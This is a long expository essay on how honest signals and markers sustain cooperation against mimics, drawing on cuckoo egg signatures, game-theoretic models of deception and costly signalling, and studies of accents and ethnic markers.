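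Mary Caswell Stoddard, Rebecca Kilner and Christopher Town tested this idea in *Pattern recognition algorithm reveals how birds evolve individual egg pattern signatures* (2014). They built a computer vision tool that finds and compares recognisable features in images, much as face-recognition software does, and used it on hundreds of eggs from eight hosts of the common cuckoo. The hosts whose eggs cuckoos mimicked best had the most recognisable patterns.

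Some hosts achieved this by laying eggs with very similar patterns within a clutch, some by having patterns that differed strongly between females, and some by having especially complex patterns. According to the University of Cambridge, some species combined two of these strategies but none used all three. Kilner's explanation was that such a signature would be "too complex to be easily recognised". Dixit (2023), in *Repeatable randomness invariant properties and the design of biological signatures*, similarly notes that complexity makes forgery harder but may also have drawbacks.

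Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, measured how much information eggs could carry about who laid them. They studied 11 warbler and 11 weaver species from southern Zambia, some of which host cuckoo finches or diederik cuckoos. For each egg they recorded nine features, including brightness, background colour as a bird would see it, and the size and spread of the markings. They then used these features to calculate the entropy of each species' eggs, a measure of how unpredictable the eggs look.

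Entropy is higher when individual features vary more and when they are less correlated. If a species has ten background colours and ten spot sizes, and each colour always occurs with one particular size, there are ten kinds of egg. If colour and size vary independently, there are a hundred, and a parasite's egg that matches the host's in colour will usually differ in spot size.

Parasitised species had higher entropy, by 1.04 (standard error 0.31). About 0.63 of this difference came from more variation in single features and 0.40 from weaker correlations. Caves and colleagues emphasise the correlations because that result held under every definition of a parasitised species they tried, while the result for single features was significant only in their main analysis. But single features made the larger estimated contribution, so the data don't show that correlations matter more. They do suggest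 that a host can make its eggs harder to copy without evolving more extreme colours or markings.

A comparison of 22 species can't prove that parasites caused the difference. Stronger evidence comes from two populations of village weavers, whose eggs became much less varied in under 200 years without brood parasites.

### What the rejection experiments found

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, tested how well three warbler species in Zambia recognise foreign eggs. They replaced one egg in a nest with an egg from another nest of the same species and checked whether it was still there three days later. They compared the rejected eggs with the hosts' own to estimate how small a difference each species could detect.

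The species with more varied eggs were less discriminating. Tawny-flanked prinias had the most varied eggs, scoring 0.65 on an index of the average difference between any two eggs. Rattling cisticolas, which cuckoo finches don't currently parasitise at the site, came next, and red-faced cisticolas had the least varied eggs, at 0.38.

Spottiswoode and Stevens compared the two defences, varied eggs and sharp discrimination, by pairing host eggs at random with real cuckoo finch eggs. They used the experiments to predict which cuckoo finch eggs the hosts would reject. Random pairing was realistic because cuckoo finches don't seek out nests with eggs like their own. The two defences benefited hosts about equally. A red-faced cisticola has to notice smaller differences than a prinia does, because a parasite's egg seldom looks much like a prinia's.

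Hosts also seem to attend to the most informative features. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* summarises earlier work on cuckoo finches in which differences in colour, marking size and the spread of the markings predicted whether prinias, the hosts, rejected an egg. The prinias relied on the features that most reliably showed whose egg it was. A receiver can thus lower f without becoming stricter overall, by giving more weight to the features that mimics copy worst.

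Later work suggests that a strong defence of one kind reduces the need for another. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, analysed 1,942 eggs from 25 warbler and weaver species. Among parasitised species, but not unparasitised ones, those with more uniform clutches had more predictable combinations of egg features, and so less distinctive eggs. A host that already rejects most parasitic eggs because its own are distinctive gains little from making its clutches more uniform, and vice versa.

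However, species with more variation in single features had less uniform clutches whether or not they were parasitised. This may simply reflect how birds produce eggshells. A female whose egg colours and markings can vary widely may find it hard to repeat a pattern from one egg to the next.

Rejection rates also depend on whether the birds can see the eggs. In *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, tits rejected foreign eggs while incubating but not while still laying. During laying they cover their eggs, usually with moss, which probably hides the foreign egg too, so acceptance doesn't always mean that the copy is good.

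### How far the egg evidence carries over

These birds are identifying their own eggs, not choosing partners to cooperate with. A host only has to recognise her own signature, so she benefits if no other female has one like it. A cooperation marker has to be recognisable to strangers, so individuals with unusual markers find fewer partners, as in Crozier's paradox, even though they are harder to copy. The egg studies are therefore a better guide to cooperation between individuals who know each other than between strangers. Paper wasps, for example, recognise individual nestmates by the markings on their faces and abdomens, so an impostor would have to copy a particular wasp.

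The second difference is who loses from a wrong rejection. A host that throws out her own egg loses it, so selection keeps her from being too strict. A cooperator that wrongly refuses another cooperator saves c, while its partner misses out on b. The cutoffs in the table are therefore best for cooperators as a group, but selection won't necessarily keep individuals at them.

The findings about copying are easier to apply to cooperation. A marker made of several features that vary independently should be harder to copy, whether it identifies an egg or a partner. This fits Kroumi's finding that tags with more independent features made cooperation easier to sustain.

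### When deceit and detection both evolve

So far h and f have been fixed, but mimics can get better at deceiving and receivers at detecting. Suppose cooperators accept plain defectors 10% of the time, and a disguise raises this to 60% but takes 0.3 from the defector's payoff in every encounter. With b = 3, being accepted more often earns the defector an average of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 more for each cooperator it meets, so the disguise is worth having if cooperators make up more than a fifth of the population.

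McNally and Jackson argue that cooperation favours deceit. In their model, conditional cooperators recognise simple cheats and refuse to cooperate with them, which gives an advantage to cheats who can misrepresent what they have done or intend to do. In their comparison of primates, species that cooperated more also tended to deceive more, as the model predicted. But a comparison of living species can't by itself show whether cooperation or deception came first.

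Now suppose a cooperator can give up 0.1 per encounter to check for deceivers, so that it accepts them only 10% of the time. With c = 1, checking saves it an average of 0.5 each time it meets a deceiver, so checking is worthwhile only if deceivers make up more than a fifth of the population. Cooperators that check can make deceivers rare, but then they do worse than cooperators that don't check. Once enough cooperators have stopped checking, deceivers do well again.

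Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, simulated a model with a cycle much like this one. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1, and players can give up 0.3 for information about their partners. Informed cooperators recognise every kind of defector, but informed defectors can deceive unconditional cooperators. In one possible cycle, informed cooperators displace informed defectors. Unconditional cooperators then displace informed cooperators because they save the 0.3, and informed defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators. Plain defectors can take the place of informed ones in a similar cycle.

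They also revisited Szolnoki and Perc's model of defectors who give up some of their payoff to disguise themselves, this time with cooperators who recognised plain defectors 80% of the time and never recognised disguised ones. They then made one type at a time slower to switch strategies. Making plain defectors slower to switch increased the number of cooperators. Making cooperators slower to switch benefited the disguised defectors most. Fewer cooperators turned into disguised defectors, which reduced the number of plain defectors, who normally keep the disguised ones in check. In a cycle like this, protecting cooperators directly can mainly help the mimics who exploit them.

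### When deceit costs too much to spread

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) asked whether such a contest can stabilize. In their model, each individual inherits a set of preferences and a level of cognitive skill. Its preferences determine how it plays, but they can differ from the payoffs that determine how many offspring or imitators it has. For instance, an individual might prefer to cooperate with a cooperator even though defecting would earn more. The lowest skill level carries no penalty, and each higher level subtracts more from the individual's payoff.

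When two individuals of different skill meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what it will do. The partner then takes the action it prefers given that belief. If there is no deception, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium, in which neither would prefer to change its action given what the other does.

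Heller and Mohlin found that in almost all games, a population can be stable against newcomers only if its members choose actions that give the highest total payoff. The reason is a version of the secret handshake in which newcomers recognise each other by their preferences instead of a signal.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves mutual cooperation as the only candidate. It is stable if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is no more than the effective cost of deception. Each skill level reduces its owner's payoff by some amount and gives some chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. The effective cost is the reduction divided by that chance, at the skill level where this ratio is smallest. With b = 3 and c = 1, a successful deceiver earns 3 instead of 2, so the effective cost must be at least 1. If the skill level with the smallest ratio works half the time, it must reduce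 its owner's payoff by at least 0.5. If the reduction were only 0.4, deceivers would earn 0.1 more than cooperators on average, and cooperation would not be stable.

When cooperation is stable, everyone has the lowest skill level, and nobody deceives or invests in detecting deceit. A skilled deceiver could fool the cooperators, but would lose more by developing the skill than it would gain from the deceit. If the gain is larger than the loss, the model has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin suggest that the population might then cycle between naive cooperation and mixtures of skill levels, much as it does in Wiseman and Yilankaya's model.

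Detection can persist in a version of the model where preferences may also depend on the partner's type, including its skill. Everyone can then have the same higher level of skill, provided that deceiving people at that level isn't worthwhile and that the skill lowers a player's payoff by less than the difference between mutual cooperation and the worst payoff others can force on a player. In the running example, mutual cooperation earns 2 and that worst payoff is 0, so a population could remain stable even if avoiding deception used up almost all of its gain from cooperation.

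Two assumptions probably affect these results in opposite directions. The model makes deception extremely powerful, and Heller and Mohlin expect cooperation would remain stable if deception were weaker. But the model also assumes that people who aren't being deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. When Heller and Mohlin let them see a partner's type only with some probability below 1, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was never stable, however costly deception was.

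This seems to leave receivers much less room for error than the ratio of h to f, under which they can make many mistakes. If receivers accept 90% of cooperators and 30% of defectors, cooperators still earn more than defectors once cooperators exceed a quarter of the population. But that calculation compares only one kind of cooperator with one kind of defector, whereas Heller and Mohlin's test allows newcomers with any preferences, including some who are only slightly less willing to help.

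## Does a signal have to be costly to stay honest?

Receivers don't need to spot mimics if mimicry isn't worthwhile for defectors. Honesty depends on what a defector would lose by faking the signal, and honest signallers may bear little or no cost. The best-known account, which biologists widely accepted after 1990, mistakenly attributes honesty to the cost of producing an honest signal, which only individuals with the advertised quality can bear.

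### Peacocks and diplomas

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train attracts peahens because it is a burden. A male that has survived with a long train has passed a test that a male without one has not faced. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later extended it to all honest signals. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) recounts that the idea did badly at first. Three mathematical models failed to support it, and Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye.

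The economist Michael Spence had already published a sounder argument in 1973. He asked how employers can judge applicants whose ability they can't see. Suppose a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by $100,000. Getting it takes $60,000 worth of money, time and effort from an able student, and $120,000 worth from a less able one. Then only able students find the degree worthwhile, so employers can use it to identify them even if it teaches nothing useful for the job.

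In 1977, Zahavi suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition because the same display harms a weak male more. Alan Grafen modelled a version of this idea in 1990. In his model, better males display more because each increase in display reduces their survival less than it would a weaker male's, so females can judge males correctly. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap". John Maynard Smith, an early critic, apologised to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting, and Dawkins revised his view in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

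### Why honest signallers may pay nothing

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's equations don't support his conclusion. The equations show how much more a stronger display must cost a weak male than a strong male, but they don't determine the total cost to honest males. Grafen got a positive total because he also assumed that the cost to the lowest-quality males is zero.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point for a wide class of games in which a signaller asks a receiver for some amount z of a resource. The signaller's benefit is B, and the receiver prefers to give the amount ẑ, which depends on the signaller's quality, q. To make signallers ask for exactly ẑ, signalling has to change their fitness by

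T = D(q) − B′(z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε)(z − ẑ)²,

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. Further terms don't affect the result. Adding T to the benefit cancels B′ and B″, so near ẑ the signaller's fitness is

B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)².

This is highest when z = ẑ, so asking for more or less leaves the signaller worse off. D(q) is what an honest signaller loses or gains by signalling, and can be negative, zero or positive. It doesn't depend on what the signaller asks for, so it can't affect that choice. The terms don't separate as neatly when effects on survival and mating multiply, but honest signallers can still lose nothing by signalling, or even benefit from it.

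Magnus Enquist's early model of fighting shows how a signal can stay honest even if it takes no effort to produce. Animals announce whether they are strong or weak before competing for food or territory. A weak animal that claims to be strong scares off other weak animals, but it also ends up fighting strong ones. If it would lose more in those fights than it gains from the bluff, it does better to tell the truth.

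The evidence from peacocks also fits the revised theory better. According to Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, the train doesn't hinder movement, and males with longer trains take off faster. The faster takeoff is weaker evidence, since healthy males might both grow longer trains and fly better.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the theory directly with 196 students in Budapest. Each signaller was randomly assigned to be a high or a low type and sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who decided whether to give the signaller a prize of 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same amount if they gave the prize to a high type or refused it to a low type. In some rounds, both symbols cost the same. In others, one symbol cost every signaller 1,500 forints more. In the rest, it cost low types 1,500 more but high types only 200 more.

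Symbols matched types 71% of the time when the extra cost depended on type, 56% when it was the same for everyone and 49% when there was none. Honesty did not differ significantly between experiments where high types paid 100 forints for the more expensive symbol, sent it free or received 100 for sending it. But even the high types who received 100 gave up money to be honest, because the other symbol would have earned them 300.

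Even in the best condition, signals were far from fully honest. By the last rounds, over 90% of low types avoided the symbol that was expensive for them, but about a third of high types avoided it too. Across all rounds in that condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time.

### When cooperators and defectors pay the same

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors gain more from being accepted than cooperators do, whereas Spence's applicants all stand to gain the same pay rise. A defector who receives a cooperator's help gains b, while a cooperator also helps in return and gains only b − c. A signal deters defectors if it costs them more than b, and cooperators will give it only if it costs them less than b − c. If b = 3 and c = 1, the signal must cost defectors more than 3 and cooperators less than 2, so a signal that costs both the same can't separate them.

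A signal keeps defectors out after a single encounter only if the cost of faking it exceeds the cost of giving it honestly by more than c. If faking costs more than 3, the honest signal can cost nothing.

An equal cost can work if cooperators gain more from acceptance. Suppose partners drop a defector after the first encounter but stay with a cooperator for n encounters. Acceptance is then worth b to the defector and n(b − c) to the cooperator, so a single payment k separates them if

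b < k < n(b − c).

With five encounters, any cost between 3 and 10 keeps defectors out and is still worthwhile for cooperators. Two encounters are enough in principle, but the cost then has to be between 3 and 4. Penn and Számadó use the term "differential benefits" for cases like this, in which honest signallers gain more from the same response.

This calculation assumes that a defector has to bear the cost again for each new partner. If it can bear the cost once and show the marker to a different partner in each of the five encounters, it gains 15 while the cooperator gains 10. If the cost is the same for both, any cost high enough to deter the defector would also deter the cooperator. A badge that lasts for life therefore protects less well against defectors than a gift to every new partner, unless potential partners hear about past defections.

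The signal can also leave cooperators worse off. Without it, a cooperator could help each new partner once and leave those who defect. It would lose 1 to each defector, whereas the signal costs more than 3. Leaving aside lost time, cooperators gain from the signal only if they would otherwise meet more than three defectors for every cooperator. But the signal can persist even when cooperators don't gain from it, because once everyone refuses partners who don't signal, a cooperator who stops signalling has no partners. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), Carl Bergstrom and colleagues similarly found in 1997 that the cost needed for stable honesty was so high that signallers and receivers would both be better off if the signal had never evolved.

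Repeated encounters can also make low-cost signals honest. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) presents a model in which repeated interaction allows such signals to evolve despite conflicting interests. If partners stop trusting anyone who has deceived them, a liar loses future cooperation even though the signal itself costs nothing. This deters individuals who would otherwise have gone on cooperating, but not a defector who never intended to cooperate, because it gains from a single deception and would otherwise get nothing.

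### Signals that are only partly honest

A signal that is easy enough for some defectors to fake may still keep out others. In what theorists call a hybrid equilibrium, all honest types signal, some dishonest ones do too, and receivers trust the signal only some of the time.

Suppose only 5 in every 100 individuals who approach a receiver are cooperators. With five encounters and the usual payoffs, a receiver gains 10 by trusting a cooperator and loses 1 by trusting a defector, so trust is worthwhile if more than one signaller in eleven cooperates. Suppose also that the signal costs 0.6, far below the 3 that would deter all defectors. If receivers trusted every signal, every defector would give it. Only 5% of signallers would then be cooperators, and receivers would do better to refuse them all. But if receivers refused everyone, nobody would gain by signalling.

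Signalers and receivers are in equilibrium when all 5 cooperators and 50 of the 95 defectors signal, and receivers trust one signal in five. A defector who fakes the signal gains 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, which equals the signal's cost. After that cost, cooperators gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.6 = 1.4 on average. The signal is only slightly informative, because 9% of strangers who signal cooperate, compared with 5% of all strangers. Receivers do no better than if they had refused everyone, so only the cooperators benefit.

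Populations may nevertheless reach this kind of balance more easily than full honesty. Huttegger and Zollman point out in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that a state can be safe from invasion even if evolution is unlikely to reach it. Kane and Zollman compared the two outcomes in the Sir Philip Sidney game in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015). In this game, a child who may or may not be in need can send a costly signal to a parent, who decides whether to give up a resource. Maynard Smith devised the game to illustrate the handicap principle, so it should be a favourable case for costly honesty.

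Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which full honesty was stable and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of these games, hardly any populations became fully honest. Partial honesty evolved considerably more often in a matching set of games with less costly signals. When children had both a more costly and a less costly signal, partial honesty with the less costly one was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of games.

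The cooperation example suggests a reason. A cooperator benefits from a signal that costs 3.1 only if receivers already trust it more than 31% of the time. At a cost of 0.6, the threshold is 6%. Few receivers respond to a new signal, so a low-cost one has a better chance of getting started. But partial honesty also became rare when the cost was almost zero, because receivers then have to trust so few signals that the equilibrium hardly differs from no communication.

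These simulations left out mutation and chance, and they treated parents and children as separate populations. Populations near the hybrid equilibrium circle around it, with the shares of fakers and trusting receivers rising and falling in turn. But the result isn't limited to one game. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found that full honesty seldom emerged in Spence's education model either, and that partly informative mixtures were important. Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, concluded that partial honesty is at least as plausible as the traditional explanation.

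There is some evidence that partial honesty occurs. *Communication without common interest* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which people communicated partially even when signal costs were too low to align their interests. Falk, Bergstrom and colleagues report evidence for a hybrid equilibrium in a hummingbird species with more than one form. Partial honesty can be hard to recognise because it may look like full honesty with random errors. Kane and Zollman report that Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger suggested looking for variation both in who signals and in how readily receivers respond. The type of error also matters. In the Budapest experiment, honesty was incomplete mainly because high types failed to signal, whereas in a hybrid equilibrium it is incomplete because low types fake the signal.

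### When costly signals and cooperation evolve together

A signal's cost might also help cooperation by keeping the signal rare. In *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation*, Salahshour (2019) simulated 400 individuals who met at random and could send any of 20 signals before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2. Each signal had a random cost of up to 0.1, the same for everyone. Individuals inherited their tendencies to send particular signals and their rules for when to cooperate, given both players' signals.

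An individual loses little by cooperating with senders of a rare signal, because it seldom meets them, so this response can become common by chance. Once enough individuals respond this way, senders benefit and the signal spreads until defectors exploit it, as with the handshakes and tags described earlier. Salahshour calls this a "signaling war". Costly signals may have an advantage because individuals send them less often, which gives cooperative responses more time to build up.

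About half of the inherited responses were cooperative. As in the later simulation by Abolhasani and colleagues, the typical encounter paired a cooperator with a defector, and a signal's frequency correlated more strongly with the payoff it brought (0.93) than with its cost (−0.46). Costly signals and cooperation can therefore survive together even if the signals are poor evidence that their senders will cooperate.

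Abolhasani and colleagues simplified this model by making responses depend only on the partner's signal. They simulated the Snowdrift game, where helping even a defector is worthwhile, as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In both the Snowdrift game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survived without taking over, and it rose when players met only their neighbours. The rise in the Snowdrift game is notable because, without signals, meeting only neighbours often reduces cooperation there.

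They also let the game vary from one encounter to the next. Mixing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the Snowdrift game changed the level of cooperation only a little. When they mixed the Prisoner's Dilemma with the Stag Hunt, cooperation was nearly universal while Stag Hunts were common, and it declined gradually as Prisoner's Dilemmas replaced them. Signals that help players coordinate in one game can therefore remain useful even when some encounters give players a reason to defect.

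Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma survived in Abolhasani and colleagues' simulation but not in their simplified equations. To test whether the rarity of new signals could explain the difference, they added a bonus of η(1 − ρ) to the equations for cooperating in response to a signal, where ρ is the signal's share of all signals sent. With this and a smaller bonus for sending rare signals, cooperation survived in the equations too. However, they set η to 1.4 in a game where defecting raises a player's payoff by only 1 or 2, and they didn't derive this value from the simulation. Protection for rare signals could therefore explain the difference, but its real strength is unknown.

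Cooperation can also persist in a regular cycle. Müller and von Wangenheim (2019), in *Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with signals in which players' preferences also evolve. They proved that under mild conditions there is a cooperative equilibrium made up of limit cycles, loops that a population keeps repeating. People with different preferences, signals and behaviour can coexist in it. They suggest that some historical changes in norms of cooperation may have arisen this way, without an outside shock.

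Signals that deter fakers should be distinguishable from signals that work only while they are new. If a signal deters fakers, its senders should differ reliably from other people, and it can stay informative after it becomes common. If it works only while it is new, its cost should be a poor guide to its senders' qualities, and it should lose its value soon after many people copy it. Abolhasani and colleagues note that testing this would require long-term data on how such signals spread and lose their value.

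## Do accents and ethnic markers show who will cooperate?

A marker can stay reliable without burdening the people who bear it honestly if it is hard enough to fake, and a native accent comes close to this. In the Book of Judges, soldiers from Gilead hold the crossings of the Jordan and make each man who wants to cross say "shibboleth". Fugitives from the tribe of Ephraim can't pronounce the first sound and say "sibboleth", and the soldiers kill 42,000 of them. Cohen (2012), in *The Evolution of Tag-Based Cooperation in Humans*, notes that people still use such tests to identify illegal immigrants and wartime infiltrators.

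Children pick up the accent of those around them without extra effort as they learn to talk. Adults who learn a new language or dialect have to work at its sounds, and may no longer hear some distinctions, such as the one between l and r. Linguists disagree about whether the ability to learn like a child ends at a particular age, but Cohen argues that the answer matters little here. Some adults learn to pass as natives, but usually only after living among native speakers for a long time, and a stranger who wants to collect help once and leave can't spend years preparing.

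An accent shows where someone grew up, which is only indirect evidence of whether they will cooperate. Suppose half the strangers someone meets are locals, four in five locals cooperate, and no outsider does. A local accent then raises the chance that a stranger cooperates from 40% to 80%. The remaining fifth of locals are defectors who acquired the accent by growing up there, and they do better than their cooperating neighbours unless something else prevents it. *The green beards of language* makes a similar point about language as a whole. Nobody can fake the ability to speak a language, because speaking it requires that ability, but a fluent speaker can still lie.

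Daniel Nettle and Robin Dunbar suggested in 1997 that dialects could protect cooperation from free riders who move from group to group. If dialects keep changing, a free rider has to keep learning new ones. According to *The problem of opportunity* (Goodman, 2023), Nettle and Dunbar's simulation showed that mimics need not overwhelm a population if its signals are complex and its members have good memories. Memory also works against a cheat whose accent is perfect.

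Cohen thinks accent could have supported cooperation between early human groups. An accent is easy to notice, takes little effort to acquire and is hard to fake. Accents also vary gradually from place to place, so people could give the most help to those who sound most like them. For this to work, accents have to change fast enough to stay varied, but slowly enough for cooperators to recognise each other.

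### Finding people who follow the same rules

In *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (2003), McElreath, Boyd and Richerson argue that ethnic markers help people find others who share their norms. They reject the idea that the markers evolved to direct altruism, because mimics who displayed them without helping others would do best.

In their model, two people who meet earn 1 + δ each if they follow the same norm and 1 each if they don't. Suppose δ is 0.5, and people in red hats settle debts at harvest while people in blue hats settle them at once. Someone with the blue custom who puts on a red hat attracts partners with the red custom and earns 1, instead of the 1.5 they would earn in a blue hat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector gets 3 from a marked cooperator by wearing the cooperators' hat and 0 otherwise.

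In the model, a meaningless marker can also become informative. Suppose 90% of people in one village have the red custom and 90% wear red hats, while in the next village both figures are 10%. Within each village, hat and custom are unrelated. If the villages mix completely, 82% of people have a hat that matches their custom. People who prefer partners with the same hat then do better if their own hat and custom match, and others imitate them.

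Markers come to indicate people's norms only if people mix mainly with those who share their marker and tend to learn marker and norm from the same person. If people often copy a marker, such as a hat, from one neighbour and a custom from another, villages can keep different customs without hats becoming a guide to them. McElreath and colleagues predict that markers should be most informative at the borders between groups. Some data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya suggest this, but they are too limited to test the prediction.

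Markers can still become associated with cooperation, because punishment can turn a dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose a village imposes a 2-unit fine on anyone who doesn't help. If receiving help is worth 3 units (b = 3) and giving it uses up 1 (c = 1), a villager among helpers earns 2 by helping and 1 by defecting. In a village where nobody helps and nobody punishes, helping earns −1 and defecting earns 0. People in each village do best by following the local norm, so a marker can show which norm a person follows. But the cooperation depends on the fine, so an impostor who can leave before paying it still gains by copying the marker.

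### Helping one's own colour

The best-known simulation of ethnocentrism, or favouring one's own group, seems to contradict this argument. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, put agents of four colours on a grid of 2,500 sites. Each agent's strategy is to help all its neighbours, only those of its own colour, only those of other colours, or none. Helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point, and being helped raises it by 3. Offspring settle next to their parents and inherit their colour and strategy. Colour and strategy mutate separately, so defectors can have the same colour as helpers.

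After 2,000 rounds, about 76% of agents helped only their own colour, 13% helped everyone, 9% helped nobody and 2% helped only other colours. When agents had colours but met at random, only 22% helped everyone or their own colour, because defectors acquired the helpers' colours.

Hammond and Axelrod also ran the grid model without colours. In this table, "helpers" are agents who help everyone or only their own colour, and "help given" is the share of decisions in which an agent helped.

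| | Helpers, cost one third of benefit | Help given | Helpers, cost two thirds of benefit | Help given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No colours** | 74% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| **Four colours** | 89% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

When helping takes little from the helper, colours increase the number of helpers but not the amount of help, because most helpers now refuse neighbours of other colours. Colours make a large difference only when helping takes a lot from the helper.

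Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One’s Children Close Fuels It*, removed colours and local settlement from the model separately. Cooperation never became common when offspring settled at random, with or without colours. When offspring settled near their parents, cooperation rose as much without colours as with them until the grid filled up, after about 300 rounds. Clusters of cooperators then met clusters of defectors, and cooperation declined unless agents could use colour to decide whom to refuse help. Colours raised cooperation by over 40 percentage points when the benefit of help was twice its cost, but by under 10 when it was four times the cost.

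*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports more cooperation when the model has no groups. It also finds that Hammond and Axelrod's results are sensitive to their assumptions about geography.

The simulation doesn't really refute McElreath and colleagues. Its agents can use colour to direct help to their kin, because a neighbour of the same colour is often a relative. An accent would identify kin in this way only where families stay put, since a migrant's children pick up the local accent without being related to the locals.

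### Can people hear a fake accent?

Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, recorded speakers of seven accents from Britain and Ireland and asked them to imitate one another's accents. The researchers mixed the most convincing imitations with real recordings. Listeners heard clips about two seconds long and judged whether each was fake. They were right in 62% of 12,290 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. In the first round, listeners judged only their own accent and were right 69% of the time.

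That accuracy would protect cooperation only where it was already common. Suppose all real speakers cooperate, all fakers defect, and listeners misjudge each group equally often. At 62% accuracy, listeners accept real speakers about 1.6 times as often as fakers. Cooperators then do better than defectors only if they make up more than about four fifths of the population, by the formula for the accuracy cooperators need with b = 3 and c = 1. At 69% accuracy, just over 40% is enough.

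A real conversation would give an impostor away more often than two seconds of speech. Goodman and colleagues cite unpublished work on longer tests for asylum seekers, in which native Syrian listeners judged correctly 90 to 100% of the time. On the other hand, the imitators in their experiment had little practice and nothing at stake.

Native listeners were clearly better than others at judging the accents of Dublin, Glasgow and northeast England, but not the Essex accent. Goodman and colleagues suggest that a history of tension with outsiders makes people listen more carefully for impostors. This is plausible, but they proposed it after finding the differences, and some groups were tiny. Belfast natives also weren't clearly better than other listeners at judging the Belfast accent, although Belfast should be a good example of such tension.

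### Whom people favour

People notice accents. In *Blinded by the accent!*, Rakić, Steffens and Mummendey (2011) looked at which speakers people mixed up when trying to remember who said what, and found that accent mattered more than looks in how people sorted the speakers into ethnic groups.

Young children also use accent to choose friends. The blog post *accent race and social preferences* (2010) describes an experiment by Kinzler and colleagues in which white, English-speaking five- and six-year-olds in the Boston area relied on accent at least as strongly as on race. Generalising from one American city would be risky. Cohen, Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied children in four towns in the Brazilian Amazon, and noted in *Does accent trump skin color in guiding children's social preferences?* (2021) that claims about the primacy of accent had not been backed by systematic comparisons across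 cultures.

An online experiment in Denmark separated preferring someone as a friend from expecting them to cooperate. Its 4,603 participants heard local and non-local speakers and played three imaginary games with them. They weren't more generous to local speakers or more willing to trust them with money, but they were more confident that they and a local speaker would choose the same restaurant without discussing it. McElreath and colleagues would expect this result, though people might behave differently with real money.

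The participants' confidence was misplaced, because the accent changed their expectations without making coordination easier. Across the whole sample, 68% chose the same restaurant, compared with 65% of those who lived in the speaker's city. The restaurants may have been a poor test, since one was an obvious choice for everybody and local knowledge didn't help.

Markers also made little difference in a laboratory experiment reported in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* (Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez, 2022). People with visible markers played a coordination game, and in nearly every session the whole group settled on one norm and ignored the markers. This fits part of the theory, because markers can't help people predict who follows which norm when everyone follows the same one. The result also suggests that giving people different markers isn't enough to produce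 different norms.

All these experiments measure how people respond to a marker. There is much less evidence on whether people with a given accent cooperate more with those who share it.

### Signals that outsiders miss

Everyone can hear an accent, including people who dislike those who have it. A covert signal is one that its intended audience recognises and others mostly miss, such as a joke that is funny only to people with a certain background. In 2018 Paul Smaldino and colleagues modelled when such signals should evolve. They concluded that covert signals help people find like-minded partners while staying on good terms with everyone else.

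Suppose a person holds an unpopular opinion that half of their colleagues share. The person gains 1 when a like-minded colleague recognises them and loses 2 when any other colleague does. An open badge that everyone notices then yields an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 per colleague. A hint that 60% of the like-minded notice and the others all miss yields 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the person can avoid hostile colleagues altogether, the badge yields 0.5 and becomes the better choice. Covert signals should therefore be most useful to people who can't choose their company.

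Mimics can't copy a signal they haven't noticed, but that protects the signal only until they learn it, as with a secret handshake. Even then, an accent is much harder to imitate than a private joke.

### Free riders who behave like cooperators

Goodman argues that human free riders often hide by imitating cooperative behaviour itself. People may cooperate because they would rather not cheat, or because they don't expect to get away with it. He describes a 2007 experiment in which players could either divide a sum of money with a stranger or give up 10% of it to leave without the stranger ever knowing about the game. Just under half paid to leave.

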